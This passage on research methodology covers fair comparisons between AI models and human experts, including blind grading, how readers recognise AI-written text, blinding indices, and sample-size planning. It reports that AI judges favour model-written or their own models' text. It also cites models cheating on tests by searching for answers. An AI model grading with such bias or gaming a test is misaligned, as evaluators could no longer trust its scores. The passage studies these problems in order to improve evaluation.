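Several studies from 2026 use published papers as the human baseline, which answers the objection that researchers were not submitting their best ideas. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) compared proposals from a small, specially trained model with proposals derived from published papers, all in the same format. Graduate students judged 60 pairs. The model's proposals won 25, lost 25 and tied 10, though the three judges of each pair rarely all agreed.

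*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI did worse than published work. The researchers gave the literature up to the end of 2025 to agents based on six recent models and collected more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. The proposals matched the ideas in papers from 2026 only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. A good idea need not resemble what other people are doing, so experts also reviewed the proposals and papers blind. They rated the AI proposals below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

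Published papers can be too strong a baseline, however. The researchers have already run their experiments and can drop whatever failed, so a proposal drawn from a finished paper benefits from hindsight. Those who wrote the 2026 papers could also read work that appeared during the year, while the agents only had literature up to the end of 2025.

A physics study avoided this by giving people and models the same starting point. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, took eight project ideas from experts and had a researcher and three models from 2025 each write a one-page plan. ChatGPT corrected the grammar and spelling of the human plans, a much lighter edit than rewriting them in one style. The models had one attempt each, with no selection. Four human reviewers gave the human plans an average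 of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. These scores compare planning but not the ability to come up with ideas, since the experts supplied those, and nobody carried out the plans.

Replacing human reviewers with models would save money but add another bias. The two AI reviewers in the physics study scored the AI plans almost a point higher than the human plans. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) likewise found that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed.

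In some fields, AI agents can now run the experiments, so ideas can be judged by their results instead of their proposals. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that carries out a model's ideas for training language models and measures whether performance improves. Within ten rounds of proposing, testing and revising, it found training methods that substantially outperformed standard ones. *rTaste* (2026) had agents propose inexpensive experiments based on a new paper, then compared their predictions with every experiment's outcome. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at coming up with them.

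## Hiding from graders whether a person or a model did the work

Most studies with blind grading remove the names from the work but do not rewrite it the way Si and colleagues did, so graders may still work out which answers came from a model.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a test from OpenAI, let people and models hand in work in their own formats and removed the labels saying who did it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) instead had models write like law students and did not tell the examiners that any candidate was a model.

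### Unlabelled work from 44 occupations

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average and ends in a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a technical drawing. The published results cover 220 of the tasks.

Experts from the same occupation saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model did each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

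The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own models had win rates from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

Appearance affected the rankings. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. Graders can reasonably give credit for layout when the task is to make slides for a client, so the researchers could not have put all the work into one plain format without changing what they were measuring.

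Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but did not change the style or content. They acknowledge that experts may have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Errors can also identify a model. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. An expert is right to mark a document down for these squares, but may also recognise other documents with them as coming from the same source. A longer prompt, which told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them, got rid of the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Because the documents both improved and became harder to recognise, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

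Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This figure is 1 minus the average difference between two experts' scores, where a win for the model scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Two experts who picked winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. When other experts re-rated tasks GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings preferred GPT-5's work. A single ranking is therefore weak evidence. Averaging nearly 2,000 rankings removes most of the random disagreement, but not a bias that the experts share.

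### Models among the bar exam candidates

In the Thai study, 42 people preparing for the bar exam and eight models answered three essay questions on partnership and company law, each worth 10 points. The examiners wrote new questions for the study, so no model could have seen them in training.

The people had three hours under supervision and wrote by hand without electronic aids. The models had no search or other tools, and the researchers prompted them to write flowing legal prose in the style of a student's handwritten answer. The researchers then copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklet the people had used, replaced all names with numbers and shuffled the booklets.

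This kind of blinding gives graders less reason to look for signs of a model than unlabelled work does. Experts whom OpenAI hires to rank documents will probably suspect that some came from a model, and may look for signs of it. The Thai examiners had no such reason to look, though Akarajaradwong and colleagues can't be sure that none of them became suspicious.

The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the people 12.0. With only eight models and a wide spread of scores in both groups, a difference of one point could easily be due to chance. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 each, one point below the best person, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8. Of the 42 people, 15 reached the usual pass mark of 15 points. The paper's text reports that two models passed, but its table of scores shows three, because GPT-5.4 Pro got 16.

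All three examiners also graded the same 15 answers, without seeing one another's scores. Their agreement, measured by *Krippendorff's alpha* (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was only 0.36 overall but 0.75 on ten of the answers. Most of the disagreement came from three answers to the question on company directors, which reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law, a case the official grading rules do not cover. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

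Blinding cannot prevent this kind of disagreement. A gap of five or more points on one answer is far larger than the models' average lead over the people. The comparison was still fair in one respect, because a single examiner graded each question for all 50 candidates. A strict examiner would have hurt the models more than the people only if the models left out the decisive section more often.

### What writing like a student may have cost

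The prompt could have lowered the models' marks. Without instructions on style, a model will often set out each legal issue under a heading and name the law that applies. In flowing prose it may name fewer sections of the law, which at least one examiner penalised heavily. A model asked to sound like a student may also imitate a student's level of knowledge, or write only as much as a tired student would.

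The prompt could also have raised the models' scores. Thai examiners are used to continuous prose, and a page of headings and bullet points might have lost marks for its form or made them suspicious. All eight models had the same instruction, so the study can't show which effect it had, and the value of m from the first section is unknown.

Researchers could let the models answer freely first and then have someone rewrite a copy of each answer in student prose, without changing the law or the argument. Examiners would grade these copies alongside answers the models had written as students from the start. Any difference in grades would show how much worse the models do when they have to reason and imitate a student at the same time.

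The people also had to write by hand for up to three hours. Real candidates face the same restriction, so it is part of the reference condition if the question is how models would do against people in the exam hall.

### How readers recognise AI text

The length of a conversation can identify a model even when its wording does not. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) compared a specially trained model with its original version. Psychiatrists played patients in text chats with both and did not know which was which. But the trained model took a median of 60 turns and the original took 8, so anyone who had talked to both could have noticed a difference.

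A separate group of psychiatrists scored the transcripts. To find out whether these graders were rewarding length, Schmidgall and colleagues checked whether the trained model's lead grew with the number of extra turns in its chat. The correlation was 0.18, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.43. Length therefore does not seem to explain much of the lead, though a moderate effect remains possible.

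Experienced readers can sometimes tell from the wording alone whether a person or a model wrote a text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested readers on 300 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by models. Each AI article had the same title, subtitle and approximate length as a human one.

On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely or never used AI for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also mistook 52% of the human ones for AI. Their accuracy was close to chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used AI for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and mistook about 3% of the human ones for AI. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

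The experienced readers noticed words that models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists repeat "says", while models vary it with "notes" and "explains". Inexperienced readers often relied on the wrong signs. They took any fancy word as evidence of AI and expected models to make more grammatical mistakes than people, but people made more.

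Even experienced readers varied in how well they recognized AI writing. One of the five recognized only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro as AI-written, and none once the model had instructions to make its writing seem more human. The other four recognized at least 87% in both cases. A researcher who tests the blinding on one colleague could therefore get a very misleading result.

The harm from recognition depends on what graders do with it. Suppose they take d points off any work they believe to be a model's. If t is the share of the model's work that they identify and f is the share of human work that they mistake for a model's, then m = −d × t and h = −d × f, so

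change in the gap = m − h = −d × (t − f)

For a deduction of one point, the first 60 articles give:

experienced readers: −(0.93 − 0.03) = −0.90 points

inexperienced readers: −(0.57 − 0.52) = −0.05 points

The same prejudice would lower the model's score by almost a full point with graders who know AI writing well, and by almost nothing with graders who don't. If graders instead favor AI and add points, the model's score would rise by the same amounts. As more lawyers, doctors and engineers use AI for their own writing, more graders will know AI writing well.

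When Russell and colleagues added a round of paraphrasing to GPT-4o's articles, the graders' majority vote still classified all 60 articles correctly, so rewriting only the model's work would probably not fool experienced graders. Style normalisation is more likely to work because it also makes the human work sound like a model's.

Models from 2024 wrote these articles, which were all non-fiction and under 1,000 words. A spreadsheet contains less prose that could reveal whether a person or a model wrote it, and the plain lists of diagnoses in the emergency study contained almost none.

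### AI judges and AI text

Some researchers use a model as the judge instead. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether such judges are prejudiced about authorship, using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had one description written by a person and others written by models. AI judges chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair of descriptions in both orders. People faced the same choices without knowing who had written each description.

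| Type of text | AI judges who chose GPT-4's version | People who chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% |
| Abstracts of papers | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

Most people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so some of the AI judges' preference may have been justified. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the amount by which the AI judges' preference exceeds people's. This excess is 53 percentage points for products, 17 for abstracts and 12 for film summaries. Only 13 people took part, six for each type of text, so the human figures are rough. AI judges and people preferred film summaries by the older GPT-3.5 at nearly the same rate, 56% and 57%.

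None of the texts carried a label. Yu (2025) points out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the judges may not have been reacting to AI authorship itself. A judge could like a polished, confident style, whoever wrote it. Hiding the author would not prevent this preference, because a judge can notice the style without knowing who wrote the text.

A newer analysis of the same data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), fits this explanation. It tested whether each of the five models preferred its own writing to that of the other models. With adjustments for each writer's popularity and each judge's general liking for AI text, judges chose their own model's text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. That difference could be due to chance, and the true figure is unlikely to be much above 4 points. All five judges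 chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

Replacing one of these judges with a model from another company would therefore have left most of the bias in place. Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a commercial interest, but the counts behind the analysis are public. The judges date from 2024 or earlier.

Żatuchin reviews other recent results, which are mixed. Yang and colleagues tested 20 AI judges on pairs of answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Philipp and colleagues found that, on clinical questions, judges scored models from their own family higher, by 6.6 points for GPT and 11.5 for Gemma. Chen and colleagues reduced judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in one style.

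GDPval also has an automated grader, built on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. The grader agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models favour their own answers.

A rate of agreement reveals little about bias. Suppose experts prefer the model's work in 45 of 100 comparisons, with no ties, and an automated grader disagrees with them in 34. If 17 of those disagreements favour the model and 17 favour the person, the model still wins 45. If 25 favour the model and 9 favour the person, it wins

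45 + 25 − 9 = 61

Both graders agree with the experts 66% of the time, but one of them changes a narrow loss for the model into a clear win. People who use an automated grader therefore need to know which side its errors favor, as well as how often it makes them.

High agreement among AI judges does not guarantee good grading either. In the Thai study, three leading models graded the 15 shared answers with an alpha of 0.77, about twice the examiners' figure. But when Akarajaradwong and colleagues extended the panel to 26 models, 22 scored the three disputed answers much as the two lenient examiners had, and none consistently matched the strict one. The models agreed more than the examiners partly because nearly all of them missed how one qualified examiner read the rules.

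### Asking graders to guess the author

The simplest way to check blinding is to ask graders, after they finish scoring, whether they think a person or a model did each piece of work, with "don't know" as an option. Asking earlier would make them look for clues, and in a study like the Thai one it would reveal that a model may have done some of the work.

Medical researchers have long asked patients to guess whether they received the real treatment or a sham. They often summarise the answers with *Bang's blinding index*, which in its simplest form is

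index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

It runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrong, through 0, when right and wrong guesses balance, to 1, when everyone guesses right. Suppose graders give 40 answers about a model's work, of which 26 are right, 6 are wrong and 8 are "don't know". The index is

(26 − 6) ÷ 40 = 0.5

"Don't know" answers move the index towards 0 but don't count as proof of ignorance. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that this is because some people say they don't know only to appear balanced.

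Researchers don't agree on the value at which blinding has failed. A study of acupuncture trials, *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, treated values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing. Other researchers accept values up to 0.30, as in the chiropractic trial *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*. In the example above, blinding failed by either standard.

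Small samples make the index very uncertain. In *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy*, six of the 11 patients who had the real treatment guessed correctly that they had it, three guessed wrong and two did not know. Their index was 0.27, but the confidence interval ran from −0.24 to 0.78. For the 40 answers in the example, the same method gives an interval from about 0.27 to 0.73, provided the guesses are independent. If five graders made eight guesses each, the true uncertainty would be larger.

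Researchers have to calculate the index separately for the model's work and the human work, and then read the two results together. An index of 0.5 for the model's work could mean that graders can tell the difference, or that they think nearly everything came from a model:

| Work the graders saw | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's work | 26 | 6 | 8 | 0.5 |
| People's work, if graders can tell | 26 | 6 | 8 | 0.5 |
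| People's work, if graders suspect everyone | 6 | 26 | 8 | −0.5 |

The second pattern is common in medicine, where patients tend to hope they got the real treatment. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* gives the example of an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients given real acupuncture believed it was real, as did 36 of 45 given a sham version. The index is 0.5 for the first group and −0.6 for the second. The blinding had worked, because patients in the two groups guessed almost identically, although the 0.5 taken alone would suggest it had failed.

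Both patterns appeared in a trial of electrical stimulation, *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz*. The participants' index was 0.46 with real stimulation and −0.44 with the sham, so they mostly believed the stimulation was real either way. The assessor who took the measurements, and whose role is the closest to a grader's, scored 0.48 with real stimulation and 0.46 with the sham. The assessor could evidently tell the two apart, so the blinding failed.

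Even a high index for both groups does not prove that style or formatting gave the author away, because graders can also guess from quality. A patient who recovers may conclude that the drug was real, and a grader who thinks models are better than people may attribute every excellent answer to a model. Suppose such graders see pairs of answers, one by a model and one by a person, and the model's is better in 80% of the pairs. If they always name the better answer as the model's, they are right 80% of the time and wrong 20%, so the index is

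0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

for both the model's work and the human work. There was no leak, and the guesses did not bias the scores, because the graders had judged the quality first and inferred the author from it. The same thing happens in reverse when a model is weak. Patwardhan and colleagues note that experts could more easily tell the less capable models' work from a professional's, and also preferred it less often.

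Asking graders to explain their guesses helps to show whether they were responding to style or to quality. Russell and colleagues had readers highlight the passages that revealed the author and write a paragraph about them. A grader who points to em dashes or black squares has recognized a style, while one who points to an unusually good diagnosis has judged quality. Graders do not always know what made them suspicious, so a further check is to show other readers only parts that reveal little about quality, such as the covering note to a spreadsheet. If these readers can still tell whether a person or a model did the work, the style is revealing it.

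## How to design a fair comparison

Anyone planning a comparison first has to decide what counts as fair conditions, because blind grading can't correct for conditions that put people or the model at a disadvantage. Three standards are common: the same conditions for people and the model, the conditions that suit each best, and the conditions of the real job. They suit different questions, and the choice between them can change whether the people or the model score higher.

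### The same conditions for both

Giving the model and the experts identical questions, rules, time and answer forms shows which does better on that particular test. The best argument for this standard is that outsiders can check whether a tester has met it. A tester who can adjust the conditions for each side might, even without meaning to, keep adjusting them until the expected side wins.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, gave people and the model nearly identical conditions. Two people attempted each task. Like the model, they could question a simulated business user and work in the task's development environment, and the same procedure graded what they built. They had about four hours and could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the model they were competing against. On most tasks, the model's average was below the better of the two human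 scores. That average covered three successful builds, so it overstates the model's reliability if other builds failed.

The main objection to giving both sides the same rules is that a rule can burden one side much more than the other, as typing does for a doctor. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) notes that equal time does not mean equal resources, and recommends that comparisons of human and AI workflows also account for the number of workers, software licences, computing time, tokens and human attention. Some conditions have no equivalent for the other side. Funke and colleagues give the example of how long a picture stays on the screen, which matters to people but not to a network that processes each image in one go. They recommend stating every such difference and allowing for it in the analysis.

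People and a model can be tested under the same conditions in more than one way. Both could fill in a form or both could write freely, and the two tests may have different winners.

### The best conditions for each

A test of what people and models can do should let each work in the way that suits them. This standard is the closest to Firestone's idea of a species-fair test. NAAIMES argues for it on the model's side, because a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Similarly, a doctor's performance on an unfamiliar form reveals little about what the doctor could do with a familiar one.

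Giving human experts good conditions can take a lot of preparation. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience related to their tasks. It paid each to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short review before starting. The researchers then worked under the same time and computing limits as the AI. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so an AI that falls short of it may still do better than a typical expert.

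This standard is hard to apply because nobody knows when conditions are as good as they could be. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write data for improving AI models, one agent scored 0.184 with a 45-minute limit and 0.541 with 180 minutes. On its worst group of tasks, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.44. The two runs also differed in some other ways. A tester who took the 45-minute score as the agent's best would have greatly underestimated it, and the agent may score higher still with more than 180 minutes.

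A score under good conditions shows only that a model or person can do at least that well. The difference between two such scores could be larger or smaller than the true difference in ability, depending on whose conditions had more room for improvement. The model will often be closer to its best, because developers can try a hundred prompts in a night, while a person can't attempt a question afresh after seeing it.

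### The conditions of the real job

A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know what results to expect in practice. In the test, its doctors should therefore have access to their usual references, colleagues and patient records, and the model should run in the product the hospital would buy. A slow form or a tight deadline does not bias this comparison if doctors would face the same one at work. NAAIMES also recommends imitating real use as closely as is practical.

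Jobs differ from place to place and change over time. Programmers' normal tools, for example, now include AI. The LessWrong post *cyborg evals* argues that an engineer used to AI would be slower without it than engineers were before language models existed. It quotes a 2026 update from METR, in which 30% to 50% of surveyed developers said they had held back some tasks from a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Banning AI may therefore make people perform worse than they used to, but if AI is allowed, the test no longer measures people alone.

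*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, has no human baseline. It argues that people's pass rate would depend on their experience, how much time they had and whether someone checked their work, and that there is no standard choice for any of these. It instead defines a pass by what the work requires. This is enough to judge whether a spreadsheet is good enough to use, but not whether the model does better than a company's current staff. The variation in human baselines is a better reason to state the conditions, or to test under several, than to leave the baseline out.

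### Advice from psychologists and evaluators

Most official guidance covers how to test the model. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated tests and asked for comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES's document, which builds on that draft, says that human baselines should be statistically robust but does not explain how to test people.

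*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposes three principles. Researchers should design the test around the differences between human and machine thinking, give both sides matching questions, and follow the usual practices of experimental psychology, such as running a small pilot, paying participants fairly, randomizing the order of questions, checking that participants are attentive and reporting how much their scores vary. Researchers should not take the test themselves, because they have their own ideas about how to do it.

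Cowley and colleagues demonstrate the principles in an experiment on learning from a single example. People saw five examples of each of five kinds of object, and one example of a sixth kind. They then sorted more objects into the six kinds. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes with letters for names, so that neither experience nor language would help. Because people forget and the network they were compared with does not, they could also see blurred reminders of each kind while they sorted.

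The experiment included 134 people after quality checks. On hard questions, the small, older network outscored people on objects from the familiar kinds, 79.6% to 71.9%. On the new kind, it scored 36.7% and people scored 70.4%. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that people may have matched new objects directly to the blurred pictures. If so, the attempt to remove a handicap gave people some extra help.

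They advise researchers to screen out questions that are too difficult or frustrating, because people may stop trying. But if the model can answer those questions, removing them hides part of its lead. It is safer to keep them and report the results both with and without them.

Ying and colleagues address a different aim, which is to find out whether a model is *human-like*. A *human-level* model gets as many answers right as people do. A human-like one also makes similar mistakes and is uncertain about similar things. They make five recommendations:

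1. Compare the model with answers from actual people, and collect enough of them.
2. Keep the whole spread of people's answers instead of reducing it to the majority view.
3. Let each person give a graded answer and say how confident they are. When people rated how supportive the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was, they gave it an average of 69 out of 100. The official answer was simply "unsupportive".
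4. Start from a theory of the ability. Many tests of whether models understand other minds use a single puzzle from child psychology, about someone who doesn't know that an object has been moved. One review found 220 tasks and measures for this ability, and models have probably read the famous puzzle in training.
5. Use rich, realistic tasks, including ambiguous ones on which people disagree.

Ying and colleagues say their advice may not apply in the same way to tests against top experts. A diagnostic model, for example, has no reason to copy doctors' mistakes. But the spread of human scores still matters in these tests, because the average doesn't show how good doctors can be. On SDBench, the best doctor was about twice as accurate as the average one. Ying and colleagues also warn that what is realistic for a person may not be realistic for an AI system, which makes it harder to copy the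 conditions of a job.

### Measuring a format's bias

Researchers can measure how much a format biases a comparison by randomly assigning experts to different formats. Half of the experts answer in any way they like, and the other half fill in a set form. The model answers every question both ways, in separate sessions so that one set of answers doesn't affect the other. Graders aren't told whether an expert or the model wrote an answer, and they score only what both formats contain, such as the final diagnosis. Otherwise, experts who answered freely would lose points for omitting details that only the form asked for.

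Suppose the scores, in percent, are as follows:

| | Free format | Imposed format | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 64 | −8 |
| Model | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Model's lead | −2 | +14 | +16 |

In the notation of the first section, with the free format as the reference, h is −8 and m is +8, so the form shifts the comparison by

m − h = 8 − (−8) = 16 points

The model would appear far ahead of people in a study that used only the form, but slightly behind them in one that used only free answers.

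With the same four scores, the model's lead also depends on the standard of fairness. Under the same conditions, the lead is −2 points if both sides write freely and +14 if both use the form. Under the best conditions for each, people write freely and the model uses the form, so the lead is 78 − 72 = 6 points. In a hospital where everyone must fill in the form, the lead is 14 points.

Researchers also need to decide separately how much time to allow. If both groups of people have 30 minutes, the 8-point drop includes any effect of losing time to writing. A third group with the form and no time limit would help show whether the form changed people's thinking or only slowed them down.

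Later studies should be able to reuse the measured drop in people's scores for some time, as long as they use the same form with similar people and questions. The gain has to be measured again for each new model, because models differ in how much they benefit from written steps.

### How many people the experiment needs

With only a few people, an 8-point drop could easily be chance. Researchers often plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that they would detect a real drop of that size 80% of the time, and would report a difference only 5% of the time if there were none. For scores near a proportion p and a drop of d, each group needs about

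n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

independent answers. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.08, this gives

2 × 7.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 515

Answers from the same person are not independent, however, because someone who is good at the task will tend to get many questions right. If each person gives 20 answers and the correlation between them is 0.1, the number of answers has to grow by a factor of

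1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

Each group then needs about 1,490 answers, or 75 people, so the two human groups need 150 people. At ten minutes a question, they would work for about 500 hours, which would cost $50,000 at $100 an hour. By comparison, Goh and colleagues' trial of management decisions had 92 physicians.

Ignoring the correlation between answers from the same person makes results look much more certain than they are. In Cowley and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy on easy questions about familiar objects was 94.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 94.3% to 94.8%. An interval that narrow would normally require tens of thousands of independent answers, but only 134 people took part. If the correlation within each person was 0.1, the interval should extend at least 1.2 percentage points on either side of the average.

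One way to reduce the total time experts spend answering is to ask more people fewer questions each. With five answers per person, the factor falls from 2.9 to 1.4, so each group needs about 720 answers from 145 people. This halves the hours spent on questions but nearly doubles the number of experts to recruit.

The other is to have everyone use both formats, with ten questions in each. Differences in general ability then cancel out, which removes the correlated tenth of the variation, and the number of people needed is

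2 × 7.84 × 0.21 × 0.9 ÷ (10 × 0.0064) ≈ 46

That is less than a third of 150, although it assumes the form affects everyone about equally. Half the people should start with each format, so that practice and tiredness don't favour either format. The first format may still change how people work in the second. Someone who has just listed evidence for and against ten diagnoses may keep doing so mentally, which would hide part of the form's effect. A gap of a few days between the formats might help.

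These calculations also apply only to the questions used. If everyone answers the same 20, the experiment can show that the form lowers scores on those 20, but the effect might be different on another 20. Statistical models that estimate differences between questions as well as between people can help with this. NIST reports that, for tests of language models, such methods often measure uncertainty more precisely than the usual ones.

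### Seven steps for testers

Few research teams have the resources to run the full experiment for every test. The following steps require less, and they reduce the most likely handicaps or at least let readers see them.

1. **Let people practise the interface.** Otherwise their score partly measures how quickly they learn it. A few practice consultations would have helped the doctors in Google's studies for whom, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, text chat was unfamiliar. A pilot with a handful of people also shows whether the instructions make sense and how tiring the test is.
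2. **Log time.** A low score from someone who ran out of time means something different from a low score after unhurried work. For a model, the log should include tokens, the reasoning setting and the number of attempts. Cowley and colleagues also suggest asking people how demanding they found the task.
3. **Pay people for accuracy.** A flat fee rewards finishing quickly, and METR's bonuses for speed gave people a reason to abandon hard tasks. Models don't respond to offers of money, as *Artificial Effort* found, so the closest equivalent for them is probably a larger budget for reasoning.
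4. **Allow normal tools, or report results with and without them.** Microsoft's later study, in which some doctors could use references, suggests that a ban can cost people many points. AI assistance deserves its own condition, because a person with a model is a different baseline from a person alone.
5. **Score the answer apart from the written reasoning.** A single total mixes skill at the task with thoroughness in describing it. With two scores, a hospital that cares about good records can use both, and a reader who wants to know who diagnoses better can ignore one.
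6. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Two formats, three scoring rules and two ways of treating unfinished answers would give a researcher 12 different leads to choose from. The plan should name the main comparison and say whose answers to exclude. Removing careless people usually raises the human score, so researchers shouldn't decide on the rule after seeing the results.
7. **Publish the instructions for both sides.** Readers can then look for handicaps the researchers missed. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills relevant to biosecurity, prints the full instructions it gave to people, including the five-hour limit for each task and the rules on AI and internet use.

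A reporting checklist helps with the last two steps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides one for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers using it report who the people were, how they recruited them, how they drew out good performance, and how the human test differed from the model's. They also report what result would have counted against their conclusion and whether they had registered this beforehand. Nearly all of the checklist would suit a medical or programming test. In medicine, *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (2024) warns journal editors and reviewers that such claims often lack specificity and context.

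### Where the steps conflict

Experts using their normal tools could find the answers online, which is why Microsoft didn't let doctors search the internet in its first study. Models can look up answers too. NAAIMES lists this as one way they cheat and recommends switching off internet access unless the task needs it.

New, unpublished cases are the best solution, because both sides can then search freely. They are expensive to write and check, and they stay new only until someone leaks them. A cheaper compromise is to give both the doctors and the model an offline library of textbooks and guidelines that excludes the source of the cases. This library is less convenient than the tools doctors normally use, so they may still be at a disadvantage. Researchers who allow open search can record which pages each side visits and repeat the analysis without any question whose answer either side found.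 They should drop these questions for both sides so that the doctors and the model are still compared on the same test.

Paying for accuracy makes cheating more tempting, particularly when a chatbot could supply the answer. *ABC-Bench* let people use the internet but not AI, and asked those it hired through the freelance site Upwork to turn on screen capture. It also asked everyone to report their time and sources, and promised that their reported time would not affect their pay. Screen capture would be harder to arrange with doctors working on hospital computers that show patients' records.

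Practice can conflict with the need for fresh participants. Cowley and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken part in their laboratory's earlier tasks, because they might already have known the shapes. Practice questions should therefore teach the interface without revealing anything about the real questions, and people who took part in the pilot should not take the final test.

Tuning the model's prompts uses up questions that the final comparison needs. NAAIMES suggests trying out ideas on two to five questions and then, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the reported score. With 100 questions, that leaves only about 20 to 30 for comparing the model with people. A tester with few questions could tune on questions from a similar test instead.

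Publishing a full test would spoil it for later use, since future models may train on the questions. Researchers can publish the instructions, the scoring rules and a few sample questions, and keep the other questions private. Readers then have to trust that the private questions resemble the samples, unless an independent group can compare the two.
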